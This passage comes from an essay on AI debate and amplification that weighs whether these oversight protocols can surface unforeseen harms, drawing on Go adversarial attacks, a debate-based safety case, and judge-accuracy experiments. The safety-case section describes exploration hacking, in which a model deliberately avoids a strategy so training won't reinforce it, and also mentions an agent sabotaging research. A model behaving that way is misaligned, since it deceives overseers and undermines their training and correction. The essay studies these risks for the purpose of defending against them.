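Suppose another 10 of the 100 plans have a flaw in an area the model never searches, such as the plant's effect on nearby roads. Alice misses all 10, and Bob would too. If searching took no effort, Bob could find nearly all of the 10 ordinary flaws that Alice missed, but still none of the 10 in the unsearched area. The judge would see that two debaters had thoroughly searched a plan with such a flaw and found nothing, and might trust the plan more than if nobody had checked.

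Two copies of a model don't behave identically. Bob's instructions tell him to attack the plan, and the randomness in his answers may lead him to a topic that Alice skipped. This helps with dangers the model notices some of the time, but not with those it never notices in either role.

Self-play left a blind spot in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained a separate opponent only to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a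 computer's help.

KataGo had not corrected this weakness despite playing itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, in a game whose rules always identify the winner. But competition exposed the weakness once the opponent was a different system with a different purpose. This is a reason to train a critic separately from the planner.

Exposing the weakness was easier than removing it. KataGo's developer added examples of the attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new variant of the ring attack still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.

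Irving and colleagues have a good reason to use the same network for both debaters. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect. But reading activations wouldn't teach either debater anything about the ice, because neither has considered it.

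Debaters from different developers might have more varied blind spots, though perhaps less varied than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for their accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't seem to explain it. These results make it risky to assume that two strong models will overlook different things, although answering test questions is different from looking for dangers in an open-ended plan.

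### Exploring enough during training

Training can reward a debater for a good objection only if the debater tries it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present an argument for the safety of a debate-trained system that depends on the debater trying such objections. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where its developers plan to use it. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

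One of Buhl and colleagues' main claims is that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy. Training might instead stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help but a larger change might. Two debaters that never discuss anything beyond the power plant's fence could be at a local equilibrium. Their rewards would have stopped rising and their arguments would look reasonable, which is what Buhl and colleagues propose as evidence that training has settled. To establish a global equilibrium, someone would still have to show that neither debater could do much better by talking about the bridge.

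They therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. They call their focus on this failure "mostly a hunch" and recognise that training may also get stuck without any deliberate avoidance. For unforeseen consequences, getting stuck may be just as important, since a model can overlook the ice without hiding anything.

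Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to obtain such a guarantee and called this a major gap. They suggest estimating how much a debater should have been able to find by taking many answers from a trusted model and picking the best. They also suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that she wasn't holding back.

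Training Bob against a fixed Alice resembles the attack on KataGo, except that the KataGo attacker started as a random network, partly to encourage it to explore. If Bob starts as a copy of Alice, he shares her blind spots and might take much longer to overcome them.

More exploration also helps only if the judge rewards the right things, since debaters who explore widely may discover new ways to mislead the judge. Even a successful safety case of this kind would allow a small fraction of wrong answers, so Buhl and colleagues limit it to settings where a few mistakes can't do great damage. That limit may exclude a single decision about where to dig a tunnel or build a power plant.

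### Search in training and search in a live debate

Debaters can look for flaws during training, when they argue about thousands of practice plans, or during a live debate about a plan that someone intends to carry out. In training, one lucky discovery about vapour and ice can earn a reward that makes the model more likely to check for ice in later plans. A search that loses half a point in a single debate may still be worthwhile for the developers if it teaches a habit that is useful hundreds of times. The reward for a single debate doesn't include this benefit, so the developers would have to encourage wide searching in some other way, perhaps by giving debaters a larger computing budget in training.

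A live debate adds effort on the plan in question, with its particular bridge and winds. KataGo gives some idea of how much this effort can help. Wang and colleagues estimate that its network alone, choosing moves without search, plays about as well as one of the top 100 European players. With 4,096 steps of search per move, it is much stronger than the best humans. Yet their attack won 72% of its games even when KataGo used ten million steps per move. The network guides the search, so if it misjudges a kind of position, a longer search can keep exploring the wrong moves.

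A debater also needs an incentive to keep searching after training ends. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training while the system is in use, with a debate about every answer it gives. Before anyone used one of its research papers, the paper would have to pass several debates with a version of the model trained to check it. If each debate has an even chance of exposing a particular flaw, and the debates are independent, the chance that none of five exposes it is about 3%, but if the flaw lies in the model's blind spot, none of them will expose it.

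## Can breaking a question into parts give an answer no part contained?

Anything new from amplification has to come from how the parts of a question fit together, because amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent who wins by finding flaws. A series of trivial steps can lead to an answer that nobody supplied and no single step contains. The harder problem for foresight is that amplification answers only the subquestions somebody asks, and nobody may think to ask the one that connects the others.

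### Sixty-four shuffles

Eleven cards lie in a row, and a shuffle always moves the card in a given position to the same new position. For example, it moves the card in position 1 to position 4, and the card in position 4 to position 9. Where will the card that starts in position 1 be after 64 shuffles?

Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the place where one shuffle puts the card from position $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for its place after $k$ shuffles. Then

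$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

You can find where a card is after $2k$ shuffles by looking up where $k$ shuffles take it, then where another $k$ take it from there. Each column of the table shows where each card is after the number of shuffles at the top.

| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
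| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Only the column for one shuffle describes the shuffle itself. Every later entry takes two lookups in the column before it. For example, 32 shuffles move the card in position 1 to position 6, and another 32 move it from there to position 10, so the answer is 10. Sixty-six people could have filled in one entry each, and the final entry would have been no harder than the others.

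A person working alone could also get 10 by following the card through 64 lookups in the first column. Doubling takes far less work when the number of shuffles is large. For $2^{30}$ shuffles, following the card takes over a billion lookups, while doubling takes 30 new columns, or 330 entries. A person working alone could fill in those columns too, if they thought of doubling. It reduces the work because they notice that the problem splits in half and keep the intermediate answers. In amplification, distillation keeps those answers by training the model to know one column well enough to help build the next.

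### Learning without the answers

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on this task in 2018, using permutations of up to 64 elements and between 2 and 63 repetitions. They added four other tasks:

- working out a variable defined in terms of earlier variables
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the label of the tree that contains a given point

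A short program took the human's place and split each question into parts. It could ask primitive questions, such as where a single application of the permutation sends $x$, and always received the correct answer. For larger questions, the model was trained on answers the program assembled from these primitive facts and the model's own earlier answers, with no correct answers supplied from outside.

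Depending on the task, the program had to give between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question (7,000 for permutations). A model that the researchers trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took only somewhat more training steps than that model, but about twice as much computation per question.

Small errors build up because one correct answer depends on several correct subanswers. In the permutation task, the combined system was always slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below. If each of 64 lookups had an independent 1% chance of error, and any error spoiled the result, about 47% of the final answers would be wrong. The researchers moved on to larger problems only once the model matched at least 85% of the answers it was training on.

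The network task also involved some search. To improve a guess about the first step of a route, the program sometimes picked a random neighbouring point, asked the model about the distances, and kept the closer candidate. A random pick can introduce a step the model would not have suggested, but it helps only because the program can use distance to recognise the better step.

These experiments are good evidence that amplification can derive consequences nobody supplied. They are much weaker evidence about plans like the power plant, because the researchers already knew how to split every task and wrote the program to do it that way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. They also compared amplification only with a model that had seen the right answers, and not with an undivided model that could think for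 equally long.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought points out that a large enough group of its fifteen-minute workers could, in theory, carry out any computation, provided they can ask each other subquestions and pass along pointers, which are references to data they needn't read themselves. Each worker could perform one step of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They could therefore work out that the bridge will ice over, but only if someone gave them a program for doing so.

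Stated informally, the factored cognition hypothesis makes the stronger claim that people can do any task by splitting it into smaller and smaller tasks until one person can do each of them. Applied to HCH, the idealised limit of amplification, the hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question.

The version for ideal debate is about explanations. To explain a statement $s$, a debater offers further statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and claims that

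$$(s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n) \rightarrow s.$$

The opponent challenges one of the debater's supporting statements, the debater explains it, and so on until the judge can check a statement directly. The hypothesis is that every correct answer has a tree of explanations in which the judge can confidently verify every statement at the bottom.

The debate version requires only that a good tree exist, because optimal debaters would find it. It could be true even if debaters only ever explained things they already knew. In the HCH version, ordinary people have to find the tree themselves, which requires them to discover useful ways of splitting questions they don't understand.

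HCH might find a good split by trying every possible one. If everyone asked two subquestions, a tree with 99 levels below the top person would include $2^{100} - 1$ people, or about $10^{30}$. With perfect distillation, amplification could approximate that tree in about 99 rounds. But somebody in the tree must still recognise a good split. People also tend to find better splits after years of studying a subject, while everyone in HCH starts with the same concepts and has little time to develop new ones.

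### Could algebra students invent a better algorithm?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he thought amplification could not solve. Copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic each have one day to work, and each could understand algebra by the evening. Together, they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no simple metaphor that would explain the method to someone without calculus well enough for them to use it in a design.

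Yudkowsky allowed that the copies might succeed by blindly operating a larger program. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who speaks no Chinese follows written rules that make the room appear to understand it. In Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", the people could be honest and kind without making the larger program safe, because they wouldn't understand what it was doing. If such a system warned that the bridge would ice over, no person in it could vouch for the warning, and nobody would notice if the system withheld it.

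Christiano's inline replies accept much of this. He agreed that well-intentioned parts can carry out a dangerous computation, and said amplification works only if it can increase ability without carrying out such a computation. In his view, whether it can depends on how far people can divide intellectual work. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about that, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. He didn't propose to test the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, which he considered far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

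Yudkowsky also thought that amplification could improve only so far without an external score. Suppose a network's Go moves improve a little when it runs for longer, then stop improving. A second network trained to imitate the longer runs won't get past that point without training on which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than to "let the human think for arbitrarily long", but he didn't see this as a serious objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

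If, as this concession suggests, amplification can at best match unlimited thinking by one person, it wouldn't produce foresight that such thinking would miss. Its advantage would be making very long thinking practical. It might give answers that no participant could reach alone with the computation actually spent, because one call to a distilled model can replace a huge tree of earlier work.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader thought that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could probably match one scientist working for a year. The reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist working for a week, unless they became "human transistors". A week, unlike ten minutes, is long enough to learn what the others have found and add to it.

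Christiano answered that people can divide up any knowledge they can write down formally, since intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps can also reach. He recognised one exception, a skill that someone has learned through long practice and can use only with the whole problem in view. Amplification would have to relearn that skill from scratch, and if the skill depends on facts about the world, it would need contact with the world to do so. Christiano didn't regard this as a failure, because he wanted amplification to find a good way of handling data as it arrives. In the power plant example, dividing the files into subquestions would not replace the borehole that reveals the mine gallery.

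### The subquestion nobody asks

Inferring the ice on the bridge doesn't require new data, but someone has to ask a question that leads to it. OpenAI's network example includes a separate subquestion about how attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers might interact. Without it, perfect answers about each attack could still miss a danger that arises only when both happen together.

Such an omission is hard to detect afterwards. Ought notes that the whole answer can fail even when no worker appears to make a mistake, because no worker sees the whole problem. Each worker in its scheme also divides a limited budget of calls among subquestions, and must decide how much effort a topic deserves before knowing what is there. A worker who expects trouble with the river will use the calls on questions about it.

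A generic instruction might avoid this problem. Suppose the top-level instruction is to list everything the plan changes, then what each change affects, then what follows from each effect. Without anyone having to think of ice beforehand, the model might list vapour from the cooling towers as a change, the air over the road bridge as something the vapour affects, and ice on a frosty night as a result.

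With invented numbers, suppose every list has 20 items. One request produces 20 changes, 20 more requests produce 400 effects, and another 400 produce 8,000 consequences, for a total of 421 requests. A fourth level would bring the total to 8,421 requests and 160,000 items. Suppose also that the model includes the right item in 90% of the lists of changes, 50% of the lists of effects and 60% of the lists of consequences. The chance of reaching the ice is then

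$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.27.$$

A fair comparison gives the model 421 separate attempts at the undivided question, listing 20 dangers each time. If it names the ice in one attempt out of 100, the chance that at least one list includes it is more than 98%, and the tree is a waste of effort. If it names the ice in only one attempt out of 10,000, that chance falls to about 4%, and the tree does much better. The two methods do equally well at about one in 1,300. So generic questions are most likely to produce new foresight when every link in a chain is commonplace but the two ends seem unrelated.

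The tree still gives the overseer 8,000 items to sort through. If the system wrongly flags 1% of them as serious, the overseer will get 80 false alarms along with the one real warning. Keeping only the five most important items in each list would reduce the 8,000 to 125, but the ice would have to rank among the top five at every level. Freezing vapour is the kind of minor-looking effect that such a ranking would remove.

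Another approach is to list 20 things the plan changes and 20 things near the site that people depend on, then ask how each change could affect each of those things. This takes 402 requests, two for the lists and 400 for the pairs. One of the pairs is vapour from the towers and the road bridge, which is the crucial connection, even though nobody thought of it. The same approach could find the railway's rotting piles if the drains were on one list and the old district on the other.

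Checking each change against each nearby thing misses harms that need two changes at once. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, and checking each pair against 20 nearby things takes 3,800 requests. Checking every combination of facts in the files is also impractical. With 200 relevant facts, there are 19,900 pairs and nearly 65 million sets of four, and predicting the ice might take four facts, about the vapour, the wind, the frost and the bridge. Generic questions are practical only because the model leaves most combinations out, and it might leave out the one that matters. The model also sometimes can't answer these questions, so amplification has its own version of the obfuscated-arguments problem.

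Ought suggests two ways to repair a bad split. Workers could keep a question open after answering it, so that someone can later add a missing subquestion and update the answer. They could also look for gaps in the record of the whole computation. But the record may be too large for any one person to inspect, and Ought worries that inspecting it in pieces would require the same ability the workers lacked.

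### When the facts come from different experts

Even when someone does ask, a model that has all the facts may fail to combine them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured how often this happens. They studied transcendence, in which a model trained to imitate several experts outperforms each of them. Their simulated experts wrote about a network of facts with fictional names, so the model couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts.

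With skill denoising, the experts make different mistakes, and the model gives the most common answer. When 100 experts each had a fifth of the facts right, the model was over 80% accurate. With skill selection, each expert writes mostly about what they know, and the model answers as the expert who knows the subject would. Given enough experts, it became almost perfectly accurate even when each knew only 1% of the facts. In both cases, the model was more accurate than any single expert, but at least one expert usually already had the answer.

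Skill generalisation is closer to foresight because no single expert has the answer. One expert might know who a country's president is, and another might know whom that person married. Abreu and colleagues asked the model questions that combine two facts like these, such as who the president's spouse is. It recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%. When the model wrote the name of the intermediate person (here, the president) before answering, its accuracy rose to 62%.

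These results count against the claim that a model already knows whatever follows from its facts, since this one failed about two-thirds of the time with both facts available. They also show that answering a question in steps can help a great deal. But the question named both links, the president and the spouse, so the model didn't have to choose which facts to connect. The model had only a billion parameters, but the researchers' preliminary experiments suggested that a larger one would do only a little better. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which a system would need if neither its teachers nor the question indicated where to look.

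### Separate answers or one line of thought?

A model that writes out its reasoning already breaks the question into parts, so amplification has to improve on that. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Claude 1.3. One was chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Another was factored decomposition, which resembles a single round of amplification. The model writes subquestions, answers each without seeing the original question, and then combines the answers.

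| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer, after seeing worked examples | 79.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% |
| Subquestions answered in one continuous text | 85.6% |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% |

Factored decomposition did slightly better than an immediate answer but worse than chain of thought, even though it called the model more often. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, it scored 83.0%, compared with 87.3% for chain of thought. These scores provide no evidence that separate copies find answers a single copy would miss. But they come from a 2023 model and short factual questions, and today's models have been trained much more on long reasoning and dividing up work.

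Separating the subquestions also made the answers less sensitive to misleading cues. When the researchers added such cues to the questions, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with chain of thought but only 3.6 with factored decomposition. A copy of the model can't follow a suggestion it wasn't given, but a copy given only a question about how much vapour the towers emit also can't take the bridge into account.

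## Do these protocols only pass on what the strongest model already believes?

On the transmission view, debate and amplification can at best bring the overseer up to the level of the strongest model. The case for this view rests on four claims:

1. The researchers who developed debate wanted to learn what a model knows, not to add to it.
2. The main theorem about debate shows that a weak judge can check an answer, but assumes that a debater already has it.
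3. Copies of one model know the same things, so they have nothing to tell each other.
4. In experiments, debate helps when the debaters have something the judge lacks, and judges rarely become more accurate than the best debater.

Good evidence supports each claim. But together they establish the transmission view only if a model already "believes" everything it could work out, and only if the debaters are copies of one model.

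### Learning anything a model knows

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe their ultimate goal as a mechanism that lets people "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". For example, if a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan will have certain consequences, it should tell people what those consequences are. They had hoped that both debate and amplification could verify any knowledge backed by an argument, however long, whose steps people can understand.

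They limit the goal to harms from misalignment rather than incompetence. In these cases, the model knows what its plan will do and that people won't like it. A supervisor who knew everything the model knows could foresee the harm too, and could train the model not to make such plans. In the power plant example, the supervisor would learn of the harm to the salmon but not necessarily of the ice on the bridge, which the model had never worked out.

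So the developers were aiming at transmission, but a method can do more than its designers intended. They count the mechanism as successful if it favours the correct answer whenever the model can find that answer efficiently, and this includes many answers the model has never looked for. If the model could predict the ice with a minute's thought, a mechanism that met this goal would favour a correct warning about the bridge, even if the model had never thought about it.

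### Checking a count and producing one

In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice and her opponent keep halving the disputed range until the judge has only one number to check. The judge learns whether Alice's count is right, but Alice learns nothing, because she had to count the primes before she could give the right answer.

A debate about the number of primes below $2^{200}$ would take about 200 splits, which a judge could follow. Counting those primes with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) steps. The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for this computation.

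Suppose neither debater has counted the primes below 100. Alice guesses 26, one more than the true count. Bob suspects she is wrong, but at each split he has to pick a half without knowing where the error is. If only one half contains the error each time, his chance of picking the correct half in all seven splits is $1/2^7$, or less than 1%. Even if he does, the debate ends with one number that Alice wrongly called prime, and neither of them knows the correct count.

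The same applies to predictions. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a simulated process, in which Alice states the outcome after $n$ steps and after $n/2$ steps, and Bob says which half is wrong. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Two debaters could argue this way about whether a simulated winter leaves ice on the bridge. If the simulation had a million steps, the debate would need only about 20 splits, but an honest debater would first have to simulate the whole winter.

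Amplification doesn't have this problem with small counts. A person could ask one copy of a model for the number of primes below 50 and another for the number from 50 to 99. The copies could keep splitting their ranges until each had a single number to check. Adding up the answers gives 25, although nobody knew the count beforehand. This requires checking every number, while a debate follows one path to a single number.

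The theorem also doesn't rule out that debaters can discover things, because it doesn't address how they get their answers. It may even support the discovery view. If debate reliably rewards the right count, training gives a model an incentive to learn how to count. That incentive would be missing if the judge couldn't tell a true count from a false one.

### A formula for what debate adds

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, proves that two models with identical knowledge gain nothing from an idealised debate. Young compares debate with a simpler method, in which one model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles. Each answer has a score for how well it satisfies the principles. Let $K$ be the best score that the better of two models can achieve alone, and let $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta) measure the useful private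 information that the other model adds. The advantage of debate is then

$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K.$$

Young represents what each model knows as a flat surface in a high-dimensional space. One fixed direction in that space stands for good answers, and an answer scores higher the more closely it points that way. The second model's private information lies at right angles to everything the first model can represent, so by the Pythagorean theorem, the best score the pair can achieve together is $\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2}$.

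If $K = 3$ and $\eta = 4$, the pair can reach 5, so debate adds 2. If $K = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, the pair can reach $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so debate adds only about 0.05. A model that already does well gains very little from an opponent that knows slightly different things. Scores in Young's framework can't exceed 1, so only the proportions in these examples matter. Dividing the numbers in the first example by 5 gives $K = 0.6$, $\eta = 0.8$ and an advantage of 0.4.

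The formula also requires $K$ to be the better model's score, which makes the first example unusual. If the two models' knowledge didn't overlap, $\eta$ would equal the second model's own score. A second model that scored 4 would then be the better one, and debate would improve on it by only 1. Debate adds 2 only if the second model scores 3 or less alone but knows something that is worth more when combined with what the first model knows.

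When both debaters are copies of one model, $\eta$ is 0, so debate has no advantage over a single model that criticises itself. This applies to the original proposal, which has the same network on both sides.

Young didn't test the formula on real models, and several of its assumptions favor debate. It assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly and that the debaters play well enough for the pair to use everything either of them knows. The formula therefore gives an upper limit that real debates may not reach. It also assumes that the score varies smoothly along a single direction, but real principles often involve thresholds, such as whether an answer is harmful.

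The result for identical copies depends on another assumption that favours the transmission view. $K$ is the best score a model could achieve with what it can represent, not the score of the answer it gives. A model that has the facts about the vapour, the wind and the bridge can represent a warning about ice, so $K$ counts that warning even if the model has never derived it. The standard logic of knowledge relies on a similar assumption.

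In practice, a model that mentions the ice in only 2% of its answers usually falls short of its own $K$. An opponent with exactly the same facts might help it get closer, but this wouldn't appear as a gain in the formula. Young acknowledges that a model may "form new associations" when it reads an opponent's argument, and that the formula doesn't fully capture this.

### How much judges gain

Most experiments with untrained debaters measure judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer. They don't measure whether debate improves proposal accuracy, which is how often a model's own proposed answer is correct. Debate could greatly improve judge accuracy without any debater learning anything.

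In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could see the whole digit, so they only had to show the judge the right parts.

Later experiments did the same with text. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid a passage from the judge that the debaters could read. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight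 with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that when no information was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A stronger model proposed answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answers without a critic. The researchers scored judges with equal weight on recognising correct and incorrect answers.

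| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The changes for the gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair were too small to distinguish from chance.

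Debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It did not help in the gpt-oss pair, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, or in the smaller Qwen pair, where the critic was less than one point better. Where debate helped, judges ended up within three points of the critic's score. The critic had decided whether to agree before the first speech, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Because they tested only five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. But the results fit the transmission view well, since the judge mostly adopted a verdict the critic had already reached.

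Sometimes, though, the judge already had the facts it needed but missed what followed from them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem about building a tree with $n$ points, in which the sizes of all the branches must add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected any total below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and one easy case, and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a counterexample with three points and a total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tried the counterexample and rejected the program. The critic had given it no new evidence, since the judge could have derived the minimum from the problem statement alone.

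The copy of the model that wrote the program had missed the flaw too. The debater models solved 60% to 74% of problems alone but checked answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time, although checking is a yes-or-no task, so guessing works more often. So one copy may well catch a mistake that another has just made. But a developer could get the same benefit by asking the model to check its answer once, so catching the flaw this way wouldn't count as new foresight.

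A judge can also reject a correct objection. In another of their cases, the critic in the gpt-oss pair correctly identified that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge confidently rejected this objection on the false basis that the program treated 0 as a special case. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one.

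### Human and model judges

People may gain more from debate than model judges do, partly because people know less about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

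People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant. The debate group started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Combining people's votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But individual judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time, even though one debater was defending the true one.

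Model judges started with higher accuracy and had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. Carro and colleagues call this explanation plausible but unproven, because they didn't directly vary the knowledge gap between debaters and judges. It also can't explain Gemma's large loss by itself. They suggest that small models may be poor at evaluating a strong debater's arguments, so debate can override what the judge already knew.

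These results can't count against the discovery view, because the researchers wrote both statements before the debate and a judge could at best recognise the true one. A debater might have thought of a new consequence while arguing, but the final question wouldn't have measured it.

How persuasive a debater is can depend on what it believes as well as on what is true. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, then had them argue both sides. All four were more persuasive when defending what they already believed, even though another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant.

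Questions like these have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the judge chose correctly. It does suggest that debaters have an advantage when they argue for what they believe, which helps the judge only if that belief is true. If both debaters wrongly believed that vapour from the power plant would disperse before it reached the bridge, the one who denied the danger might have the advantage.

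### Flaws a model can recognise but not explain

Debate may also fail to pass on everything a model believes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could write answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and describe the flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they can't or don't express as criticism. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise.

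Barnes and Christiano describe a similar gap in people. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in an answer, but the expert may be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

If a model gives a power plant design a low rating but can't explain why, facing an opponent gives it a reason to work out what is wrong. If it then identifies the ice as the problem, the warning falls between unspoken knowledge and a derivable consequence, because the model had reacted to the danger without predicting it. One test is to ask the model directly why it gave the low rating. If it can explain with the same amount of effort, the debate only passed the explanation on. If it finds the explanation only after an opponent has refuted several wrong ones, the debate helped produce it.

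### Two models with half an answer each

The transmission view is weakest when the debaters are different models, each with facts the other lacks. Young gives a mathematical version of this case. A good answer needs two features, and its overall score is the lower of its scores on the two. Each model can provide only one feature, so each scores 0 alone. In a two-round exchange, one model proposes an answer with the first feature and the other adds the second, producing an answer that scores above 0 and that neither model had at the start. An overseer could get the same result by giving one model both sets of facts, so the example shows the value of sharing facts rather than of argument.

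Competition may prevent the models from sharing what they know. Young considers debaters who can either contribute their knowledge or hold back and argue for their own side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the joint answer is worth 10 points to each debater if both contribute, 6 if neither does and 2 if only one does. A debater who holds back also gets a bonus for competing.

If the bonus is less than 4 points, the first debater contributes and the second follows. If it is more than 4, the first debater gains by holding back, because 6 plus the bonus is more than 10. The second then holds back too. In the original debate game, the loser gets nothing for helping to produce a good joint answer, so debaters have even less reason to contribute. The pressure that might drive debaters to search for flaws can therefore also stop them from combining what they know.

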